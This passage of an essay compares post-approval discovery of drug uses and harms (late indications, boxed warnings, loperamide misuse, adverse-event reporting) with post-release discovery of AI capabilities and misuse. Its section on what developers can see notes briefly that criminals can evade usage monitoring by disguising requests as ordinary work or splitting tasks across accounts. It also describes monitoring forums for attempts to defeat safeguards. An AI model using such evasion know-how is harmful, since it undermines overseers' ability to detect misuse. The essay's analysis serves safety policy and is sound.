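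Many new uses for drugs are still approved late. *The Timing and Characteristics of Supplemental Indications for Medicines* (2026), a study funded by the drug company Eli Lilly, found that of 183 uses added to small-molecule drugs after their first approval, 44 (24%) were added at least nine years after it. Lilly benefits from evidence that companies still develop new uses for drugs that old, because prices negotiated by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, can take effect nine years after a small-molecule drug is approved.

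Even so, 24% may be too low, because some of the drugs had been on sale for only nine years when the researchers checked the labels. But the figure does not show that people discovered these uses late. The study did not cover earlier off-label prescribing, and about half of the late indications were for children, so some may have extended a familiar treatment to younger patients.

Approved indications are also a small share of the new uses people find. DeMonaco and colleagues counted 143 new uses for 29 drugs in five years, or nearly five per drug. The 197 drugs in the study of generic competition gained 116 approved indications in up to 23 years, or about 0.6 per drug. The two groups of drugs differ, and thalidomide accounts for a quarter of the 143 uses, but the gap is so large that most published uses probably never reach official action.

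### When regulators act on harms

Newly discovered harms are a closer comparison with dangerous AI capabilities than new uses are, because regulators can act on a harm even if no company stands to profit. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010. Joseph Ross of Yale University and colleagues followed them until February 2017 and counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals, FDA safety communications and new boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on a label. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. The median time to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

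A broader definition of a safety event can give a shorter lag. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted ordinary new warnings on the label. By this measure, 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The FDA had approved all 52 on preliminary evidence of benefit, so the lag may also have been shorter because researchers had more left to learn about them.

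The date of an official safety action does not always mark a discovery. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 31 drugs for rare diseases had a serious safety event, on average 4.0 years after approval. For 23 of them, the FDA strengthened a boxed warning already on the label.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the earlier stages separately. They searched the world literature for the first report of the harm that led to each withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to that report was four years, and from the report to the first withdrawal it was three. The median from launch to withdrawal was ten years. (Medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the whole.)

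Drugs whose harms were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the first report, so faster reporting would not guarantee a faster response.

Governments also responded differently to the same drugs. Of the 462, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was reports on individual patients, so officials often acted before any larger study had confirmed the harm. They may sometimes have been wrong, but waiting for confirmation would have left patients exposed for longer.

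### Discoveries that have not happened yet

The Yale study's median of 4.2 years covers only the 71 of its 222 drugs that had a safety event. It excludes harms that were discovered after February 2017 or are still undiscovered.

The median lag before discovery depends on how long researchers keep looking. Suppose that each hidden harm has a 5% chance of discovery every year. People would take about 13.5 years to discover half of the harms. Researchers who stopped looking after ten years would know of only 40%, and the median lag for those would be about 4.4 years. If they continued for 20 years at the same rate of discovery, the median would rise to about 7.5 years.

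Researchers can partly correct for short follow-up with the Kaplan–Meier method. For each year, they take the drugs that are still under observation and have had no event, and calculate the share that get through the year without one. They then multiply these shares together:

**chance of an event by year t = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)**

Here n is the number of drugs still being followed without an event, and d is the number that have an event that year. Suppose 5 of 100 drugs receive a warning in their first year, and another 50 have only one year of data. If 9 of the remaining 45 receive a warning in their second year, the raw share is 14%, while the corrected estimate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%.

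Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, used this method on 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2%) had received a new boxed warning or left the market. The estimated chance of either happening to a drug over 25 years was 20%. Half of the changes came within seven years, but pemoline, a stimulant, had been approved for almost 23 years before its entry in the standard reference book carried a boxed warning about liver damage.

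Lasser and other researchers later extended the work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. Half of the boxed warnings in this group came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, according to The Hospitalist's *Expediting drug approvals may compromise safety* (2014). Longer follow-up probably explains part of the increase from seven years to 12. The earlier figure also included withdrawals, half of which came within two years.

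The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that new drugs will behave like older ones, which may be wrong. The extended study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law intended to speed up FDA reviews. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of drugs approved after the law received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. The study could not show that faster reviews caused the difference.

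Limited follow-up can also make discovery seem to be speeding up. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner a report of harm appeared, and they mostly credited better monitoring. But their list includes only drugs withdrawn by 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could be on it only if the harm was found within eight years, whereas a drug launched in 1965 had 48 years. Some of this pattern would therefore appear even if monitoring had not improved, though it may well have.

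The Lilly-funded study has a similar problem. It found that the average gap between a small-molecule drug's successive indications was 4.0 years for older drugs and 2.0 years for those approved from 2016 to 2023. The newer drugs have not been on sale long enough to have many long gaps, so the difference may not reflect faster development, as the researchers thought it did.

### The same clocks for AI

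Two of the AI cases have good enough dates for a similar table:

| Event | Lag for chess with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Lag for step-by-step prompting with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | same day | weeks |
| First public record | same day | weeks |
| Confirmation | hours for a repeat, four days for a larger test | about a year and a half to the best-known paper |
| Official action | none known | up to three years, if standard use in training counts |

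Slatton reported the chess skill at 11:27 p.m. UTC on the day of the model's release. Another user reproduced it about three and a half hours later. Carlini published chess puzzle results four days after the release.

Step-by-step prompting seems to have taken much longer to discover if one counts only academic papers. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that the best-known paper on the technique came out 19 months after the paper introducing GPT-3. Matuschak treats this as a case of people discovering a year and a half later that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, and suggests that reliable testing before release may not be possible.

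The 19 months is the time between two publications, but users had found the technique within weeks of GPT-3's release. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. Academic researchers took longer to measure how much it helped.

The shorter lag weakens Matuschak's argument a little, because a developer can more easily spend a few weeks on extra testing than a year and a half. Its testers would still have to think of the technique, though.

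Official action hardly applies to either case, because nobody needed permission to use a model for chess or arithmetic. The nearest equivalent is a developer's decision to build a discovery into its products. By 2023, for example, developers were routinely training models on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

The discovery time for ciphers is harder to measure. Older models may also have had the skill, so it is unclear which model's release to count from.

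These lags are far shorter than those for drugs, but two famous cases are not a representative sample. People remember the chess discovery partly because it was so quick. If users take years to notice a capability, they are less likely to record when they first saw it, and a capability that nobody has found leaves no record. GPT-3 is also only six years old, so no lag since its release could yet match the 12 years that half of boxed warnings took.

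### Seeing something and recognising it

A doctor or user may see something new without realising that it matters, as seems to have happened with botulinum toxin. Before the 1989 approval, about 240 investigators had collected data on thousands of patients. *Use of Botulinum Neurotoxin in Ophthalmology* notes that the treatment reduced facial wrinkles in people with blepharospasm, so many doctors probably saw the effect and either gave it no thought or considered it a pleasant side effect. Carruthers had the unusual advantage of being married to someone who was looking for a wrinkle treatment.

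Even after she recognised the possibility, other people were slow to accept it. She told Dermatology Times that recruiting the first 30 patients took three years because injecting a toxin for cosmetic reasons was "such a fringe idea". Attitudes changed quickly after the 1992 article. By 1997, five years before the FDA approved the cosmetic use, demand had grown so much that the manufacturer temporarily ran out.

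For this use, then, recognition and acceptance took longer than observation. The data on withdrawn drugs cannot show whether that is generally true of harms, because they begin with the first published report, and a doctor who mistakes a side effect for an ordinary illness doesn't publish one. The four-year median before that report could include years in which doctors repeatedly saw the harm without recognising it.

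An AI capability may not show until someone prompts the model in the right way. A patient's frown lines soften whether or not the doctor is looking for the effect, but a language model may play chess badly until the user changes the prompt. An early post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, reported that ChatGPT could play at a rating of about 1000 if prompted correctly. The post now opens with a note that this rating understates what OpenAI's models could do, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at around 1800 to 2000.

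People were still learning how to bring out the skill 14 months after Slatton's report. Willison (2024) describes experiments in which adding three worked examples to the prompt greatly improved how OpenAI's models played. The experimenters also had the models repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. Some of the models were newer than Slatton's report, so it is hard to say how long the skill had been hidden in each.

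Academic publishing can add further delay. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how research papers describe AI capabilities, cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models. On some agent tasks, METR found that changing how a model's abilities were elicited made much more difference than changing the model version. A paper can accurately report that a model failed under weak elicitation and still mislead readers about what the model can do, especially if a newer version is out by the time they read it.

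Recognition is probably the slow step for many drug uses, but for AI the slow step can come earlier, when someone has to get the capability to appear. Once it appears, a user can recognise a won chess game immediately, but news of a capability may take a long time to reach people who can act on it. AI Dungeon's players understood what they had found in July 2020, while many researchers learned of the technique only from later papers.

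### Models that disappear before the clock stops

A drug can stay on sale for decades, which gives people time to make slow discoveries. AI developers replace their models much sooner. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, three years after its release. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* reports that OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release.

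Models can leave the main consumer product even sooner. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, although programmers could still use it. New versions also arrive quickly, with GPT-6.2 Sol coming out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

For the median drug with a safety event, the first official action took 4.2 years. If action on an AI model's dangers took as long, OpenAI would have retired all of these older models first. Retiring a model removes its danger, provided nobody outside the company has a copy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the model could do. People can keep running open-weight models for years after the developer has moved on, so slow discoveries, including dangerous ones, remain possible.

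Retiring a model does little good if the next one has the same capability. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and all of them have the same dangerous capability, which nobody has noticed. A user discovers it two months after the third release, which is 14 months after the first. A study that measured the lag from the most recent release would make discovery look quick, even though someone who found the capability early could have exploited it for more than a year.

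The two lags are nearly the same for step-by-step prompting, because GPT-3's predecessors apparently did not benefit from it. They may differ for chess, because OpenAI's earlier models could have had some skill at it.

The lag for a model better measures how quickly users found what its developer missed. For judging how long people were exposed to a danger, the lag for a capability is more useful, but measuring it requires testing the older models.

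When one drug gets a warning, similar drugs can take years to get the same one. Suddenly stopping beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, can make heart disease worse. Lasser and colleagues found that timolol received a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while the entries for three other beta blockers had no such warning. They recommended that the FDA review the labels of all similar drugs whenever it discovers a serious harm in one. AI developers could do a similar review much faster by trying a newly reported prompt on every model still in use.

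## Dangerous uses that users keep quiet

People were glad to talk about most of the discoveries so far. The doctors, patients and chess players had nothing to hide, even if many of them never published anything. But the fourth premise of the argument from drugs to AI is that dangerous uses come to light through the same channels as useful ones. Whether they do depends largely on what people gain or lose by reporting them.

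### What finders gain by speaking

A doctor who finds a helpful new use for a drug can publish it and take credit. A patient who suffers a side effect has reason to complain, because that may lead to treatment or compensation. But someone who finds a harmful or illegal use has good reason to hide it from the authorities, who might punish them or stop the use. It is safer to tell people who want to do the same thing, and they may offer advice in return.

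People who deliberately look for a harmful use nearly always recognise it when they find it, but hardly ever report it. Suppose 1,000 people each find a new use for a product. If 5% of them publish, the same share as in the Sermo survey of doctors, the formula for expected reports gives 50 public reports. If the use is criminal and only 1 in 1,000 tells the authorities, the formula gives one report.

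Users may not tell even their peers about profitable uses, so these may stay hidden longer than uses that people share out of sympathy or enthusiasm. People who treat their own drug withdrawal with a cheap pharmacy medicine lose little by telling others. But fraudsters who find that an AI model writes convincing scam messages would help their competitors by sharing this, and the developer would be more likely to notice if the discovery spread widely.

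### Loperamide

The closest parallel among drugs is loperamide (Imodium), a diarrhoea medicine that the FDA approved in 1976. It is an opioid, but at normal doses it acts on the gut and hardly reaches the brain. Experts therefore thought it had no potential for abuse, and Americans can buy it without a prescription. Some people dependent on opioids discovered that very large doses eased their withdrawal symptoms or made them high. Such doses can also disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally.

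These users told one another about it online. In *A Web-Based Study of Self-Treatment of Opioid Withdrawal Symptoms with Loperamide*, Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues (2012) collected posts that mentioned loperamide, or its brand or slang names, from a public website where people discuss illegal drugs. The first post dated from 2005, and discussion grew substantially from 2009 to 2011.

*I just wanted to tell you that loperamide WILL WORK*, the full study by Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues, appeared in June 2013. By then they had found about 1,290 posts. They took a random sample of 258 and recorded why people used the drug, how much they took and what side effects they had. People mostly discussed relieving withdrawal, and discussion increased most in 2010 and 2011. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, reports a tenfold increase between those two years.

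More posts do not necessarily mean more users, because a few enthusiasts can write many posts and the website may have been growing. The study also covered only one site. But poison centres, which advise the public and doctors on poisonings, were getting more calls about loperamide in the same years. The National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS, 2016) reports that calls about intentional abuse or misuse of the drug rose from 87 in 2010 to 190 in 2014. Vakkalanka, Charlton and Holstege (2017), in *Epidemiologic Trends in Loperamide Abuse and Misuse*, also counted suspected suicides, and found a 91% increase from 2010 to 2015, with 15 deaths.

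The sequence of events was as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The Texas poison centres record their first case of misuse |
| 2005 | The first post about it appears on the forum |
| 2009–2011 | Forum discussion grows quickly |
| June 2012 | Researchers present the forum study |
| June 2013 | They publish it in a journal |
| April 2016 | NDEWS asks its members what they know about loperamide misuse |
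| June 2016 | The FDA warns the public about heart problems |
| Spring 2017 | The FDA adds a warning to the label |
| January 2018 | The FDA asks manufacturers to limit package sizes |
| September 2019 | The FDA approves the new packaging |

Poison centres had the earliest cases, but researchers first described the trend from the forum. The Texas centres recorded only 19 cases from 2003 to 2015, and Washington State's centre about nine from 2006, too few for either to notice much of a pattern. The national analysis by Vakkalanka and colleagues came out only after the FDA's warning. In Europe, reports of loperamide misuse to the medicines regulator have been rising since 2014, according to Schifano and Chiappini (2018), in *Is there such a thing as a 'lope' dope?*

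### Why action took years

The FDA issued its warning 11 years after the first forum post and three years after the forum study appeared in a journal. This is partly because forum users wrote mainly about relief from withdrawal, while the FDA was warning about danger to the heart. Doctors learned about that danger from patients who reached hospital, and they published most of their case reports late. *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* (Patel, Rine and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found 54 case reports of misuse and abuse from 1985 to 2016, 33 of them from the last three years of that period.

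The FDA's reporting system held little evidence. In the 39 years to 2015, the FDA received reports of 48 people with serious heart problems linked to loperamide, ten of whom died. More than half of these reports came after 2010. *Adverse event detection using the FDA post-marketing drug safety surveillance system* (2017) gives drug abuse as the reason for use in 22 of these cases and diarrhoea in 17. A reviewer who saw one or two such reports a year, some about people who took the drug for diarrhoea, could easily have missed the connection with abuse.

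The poison centres' overall figures were even less helpful, because they hid the rise in abuse. Patel and colleagues found that the rate of all loperamide cases fell from 0.44 per 100,000 Americans in 2010 to 0.36 in 2015, while the rate of abuse cases quadrupled from 0.005 to 0.02. Children under six accounted for nearly half of the cases in which loperamide was the main substance. Most of them had swallowed it by accident, and these accidents were becoming less common.

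The FDA took more than three years after recognising the danger to change how companies sold the drug. In January 2018 it said that reports of deaths and serious heart problems were continuing despite its earlier warnings (FDA, 2018). Scott Gottlieb, then the head of the agency, wrote to manufacturers asking for smaller packages. He explained in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new steps* that abuse required very large quantities, which people often bought in big bottles from online shops. He also planned to ask those shops to take voluntary steps. Twenty months later, the FDA approved changes that limited the amount in each carton and required each tablet or capsule to be individually wrapped (ACP, *FDA limits packaging for loperamide to encourage safe use*, 2019).

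Abuse declined, but the new packaging cannot have started the decline. The rate of abuse cases tripled from 0.02 per 100,000 in 2015 to 0.06 in 2016, then fell to 0.01 by 2022. Cases with serious outcomes peaked in 2017, two years before the FDA approved the new packages. Patel and colleagues think the FDA's actions as a whole may have helped, but they acknowledge that their study cannot establish this. During the same period, manufacturers ran an education campaign and treatment for opioid dependence expanded.

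The jump in 2016 is also hard to interpret. National newspapers covered loperamide abuse that May, a month before the FDA's warning. The publicity may have made doctors quicker to recognise cases and call a poison centre, or more people may have learned about the use from it. An official warning about a dangerous use can also spread that use if the warning reaches people who would like to try it.

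### Learning about misuse without a confession

Researchers who study drug misuse have several ways to learn about it that do not require people to report themselves to the authorities.

Poison centres hear about misuse because someone needs urgent help. They record cases in a standard form and in near real time, so national trends are visible if someone looks for them. But they hear only about people who become ill, and only if the patient, a relative or a doctor calls.

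Surveys can reach people who never become ill. The *Combined Loperamide Surveillance Report* (2019), sponsored by Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Imodium, includes a 2016 online survey. It estimated that 2.5% of American adults, or about 6.2 million people, had ever used loperamide against the directions. Most were treating a medical problem. About 0.1% of adults had used it for enjoyment or to get high, and another 0.1% had used it to treat withdrawal, though the two groups may overlap.

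One tenth of a percent of American adults is about 250,000 people. *Notes from the Field*, by Eggleston, Marraffa and colleagues, reports 179 cases of loperamide abuse in the national poison-centre database from January 2008 to March 2016. If the survey is right, the centres heard about fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who had taken the drug to get high. The survey may overstate abuse, because its respondents had volunteered for an online panel and a few careless answers can produce a figure as low as 0.1%. But even if it overstates abuse tenfold, more than 99% of the people who abused the drug never appeared in the database.

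Johnson & Johnson also compared poison-centre cases with sales and described the rate of misuse as very low. At its highest, it was about one intentional case for every four million tablets, capsules or liquid equivalents. But a rate per tablet is a poor measure of urgency, because a use can be rare among all the tablets sold and still kill people.

Forums show what users tell one another. Undark's *To Tackle Drug Use, Researchers Turn to Online Forums* (2019) describes a program that examined nearly 1.5 million posts from 63 Reddit communities about recovery from opioid addiction. *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* (McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues, 2014) examined how people online reacted when Purdue Pharma changed its painkiller OxyContin to make it harder to abuse. Some Purdue staff took part in the study, which included people's attempts to defeat the new design.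 An AI developer could use the same method to learn how people are trying to get around a new safeguard.

Forum monitoring depends on continued access. Undark notes that researchers lose data when police close an illegal marketplace, and *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* warns that changes to platforms' data access rules threaten this kind of research. It proposes following several platforms at once, which would also cover a wider range of people.

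The loperamide researchers searched for the drug by name, so someone must already have suspected that it was being misused. In April 2016 NDEWS likewise asked its network of more than 1,200 researchers, practitioners and other members about loperamide by name. Eighteen replies, half of them from poison centres, showed misuse in 13 states. Much of this knowledge had existed for years, scattered among people nobody had asked.

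### What an AI developer can see

The loperamide case weakens the fourth premise, because doctors who discover a helpful use can announce it in a journal, whereas loperamide misuse came to light mainly through forums and hospital emergencies. The premise may be even weaker for AI. People who misuse loperamide endanger themselves, so some eventually need a doctor, who may find out what they took. People who use an AI model for fraud or hacking harm others, and although the victims may report the crime promptly, they usually cannot tell whether the criminal used AI, let alone which model.

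A company that runs a model on its own computers can log what users ask and how the model responds, whereas Imodium's maker cannot watch what people do with its tablets. The AI company can therefore discover a dangerous use even when every user is trying to hide it. It still has to find the relevant conversations among a vast number of innocent ones, and criminals can make this harder by presenting a request as ordinary work or dividing a task among several accounts.

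Developers publish some of their findings in threat reports, which describe criminal or hostile uses of their models. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* mentions Anthropic's warning that AI is enabling cybercrime. A useful threat report would give the dates of both the first misuse and its detection, because the gap shows how long the misuse went undetected.

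Even with good dates, threat reports would give a biased picture, because they can only include misuse that somebody detected. Suppose 100 careless criminal groups and 100 careful ones each use a model for six months. Each month, the developer has a 20% chance of catching a careless group and a 2% chance of catching a careful one. It would catch about 74 of the careless groups and 11 of the careful ones. Careless groups would make up 87% of the cases in its report, although they are only half of the groups misusing the model. Readers would probably conclude that criminals are less skilled and easier to catch than they are.

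Developers can partly avoid this problem by simulating misuse instead of waiting for real criminals to find a weakness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. In simulated attempts at misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable. A rival has less reason than the model's own developer to overlook a weakness. But simulations cover only the kinds of misuse that testers think of.

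### After the weights are public

A developer can read logs and close a criminal's account only when it hosts the model, not when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. If the developer discovers a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, it also cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

The FDA's limits on loperamide packaging applied only to new cartons, but people use up their tablets and must buy more, so a change in packaging gradually affects nearly everyone. Model weights never run out and users can easily copy them, so releasing a safer version does not remove the old one from use.

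Investigators can still study seized computers, and researchers can still read forums where people exchange methods, as they did for loperamide. Outside researchers can also test the same weights that criminals use, for as long as they like and without the developer's permission. Openness may therefore help them discover a capability sooner, but it makes acting on the discovery much harder. The case for surveillance after release is weakest for open-weight models, because its value depends on someone being able to act on what is found.

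### When developers find the danger first

In at least one important case, developers found a dangerous capability before ordinary users could. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the set of mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it.

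The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years as originally planned.

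Both companies were deliberately looking for such capabilities. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. Their researchers had several advantages over users. They knew what a dangerous result would look like, had early access to the models, and had a reason to tell the government. A foreign spy agency that found the same weaknesses with a public model would have a strong reason to keep them secret and use them.

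Anthropic had already shown that such a search could work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a significant weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods because people still rely on the cryptography involved.

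The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so we can't work out how long they took to recognise the danger or tell the government. The case doesn't prove that developers will usually find dangers first either, because their announcement can't include anything they missed that a user discovers later. But two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

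OpenAI also identified a danger before it broadly released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports OpenAI's September 1 statement that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers at first. Trusted testers can try some of the varied uses that the public would, while the developer still knows who they are.

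Developers also have mixed motives. At the time of the Astra announcement, both companies hoped to sell shares to the public. According to Axios, they were trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A developer may play down an alarming discovery because it can delay a profitable product, or publicize it because it shows how capable the product is. Outsiders therefore have reason to want their own tests, even when a developer seems candid.

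### Testing a feared use

People can be wrong about dangerous uses as well as helpful ones. A working attack on a cipher proves that the danger is real, but only a trial with a comparison group can show whether a model helps people with difficult laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological content switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the main laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The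 staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the other group did, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

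The effect was much smaller than one might reasonably have expected, given that the best models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests before the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. A model's high score on a written test was therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with its help, much as a drug's success in a dish of cells does not reliably predict whether it will help a patient.

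But the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers designed an additional analysis that combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed with AI) to 2.62.

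The trial also was not designed to measure the worst case. Its participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and people with more experience might have got more from the same models. But the participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, and they did not have to obtain the materials or combine all the steps, as a real attacker would.

Another problem was that the models kept changing. Two new ones came out during the eight weeks, and participants got access to both. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about biological and chemical weapons, but it concerned a much newer model, so the trial's result does not contradict it.

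## Reporting systems for drugs and for AI

The loperamide cases in the FDA's files came from spontaneous reporting, a system in which clinicians, patients or companies report suspected harm as they notice it. Several researchers now want a similar system for AI. Whether it would reveal dangerous capabilities depends partly on how regulators turn scattered reports into a decision, and on how much people leave unreported.

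### From a report to a decision

If a patient develops a liver problem a few weeks after starting a new drug, the patient or doctor may report it to the FDA but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must pass on any reports it receives. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that manufacturers' reports count as "expedited" if the outcome was serious and the drug's label does not mention the event.

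The FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). In March 2026 the agency moved these reports to a new database, where it is also combining its separate systems for vaccines, medical devices, food and other products.

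A reviewer can judge a single report with the Naranjo scale, ten scored questions that include whether the event came after the drug, whether something else could have caused it, and whether there is objective evidence for it. A drug that scores nine or more is rated a "definite" cause, five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful". The work is slow because one report can list many drugs and many events. The 215 reports that Lopez and colleagues studied contained 1,562 drug-event pairs. When AI agents gathered the evidence and a person did the scoring, the final category matched the experts' in 79% of pairs.

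Even experts often can't tell from a single case whether a drug caused the harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to it. Three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

Regulators therefore look for a signal, a pattern in the reports that suggests an unknown effect and calls for investigation. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, staff regularly search the database, enter possible signals in a tracking system and publish a list every quarter. Listing a drug means only that the agency is looking into it. Reviewers then weigh the reports along with other data, such as trials and health records. They may decide that the drug is not to blame, change its label, collect more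 data or suspend its sale.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed the 603 potential signals the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019, typically about 48 a year. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them and had acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the label. The researchers also looked for published studies on the signals listed in 2014 and 2015. They found relevant research on 57 resolved signals, but it supported the FDA's action for only 17. The agency may have had evidence it did not publish, or may have acted on little more than the reports.

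### One calculation

Nobody knows from the reports alone how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts compare reports with other reports. In a disproportionality analysis, they check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all others. For example:

| | Reports that mention the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug being studied | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
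| All other drugs | 1,000 | 499,000 | 500,000 |

*Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario* gives the formula for the most common measure, the proportional reporting ratio:

**ratio = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 500,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10**

If the drug were like the others, about two of its 1,000 reports would mention the event. Analysts often require a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* uses these thresholds. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. Here it is about 159, and the drug easily passes all three tests.

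A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the event ten times as likely, because the ratio does not account for how many people took the drug. It would be 10 whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 patients (one report for every 500) or ten million (one for every 500,000).

The ratio can also change even if the drug is no more or less dangerous than before. Suppose a news story about nausea prompts another 4,000 people to report that the drug made them feel sick. The 20 reports are now 0.4% of the drug's total, and the ratio drops from 10 to 2. Publicity about the event described in those 20 reports would push the ratio up. The patients' illness can also affect the ratio, since people who take a heart drug will have heart attacks whether or not the drug causes any.

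Researchers often forget these limits. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 66% of published analyses read too much into their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused the event or by treating the ratio as a measure of risk. A low ratio also does not rule out that the drug caused the event. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend reading the individual reports and then, in many cases, running a study that compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

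### Harms that nobody reports

The usual estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the harms that researchers found by close monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the harms went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of reactions, but says the true extent of under-reporting is unknown.

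Serious harms are reported only modestly more reliably than others. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The country had 674 episodes over six years, and the national programme received reports of only 4% of them. But at one Australian centre, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. This gap suggests that local habits matter a great deal. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting, which training could change.

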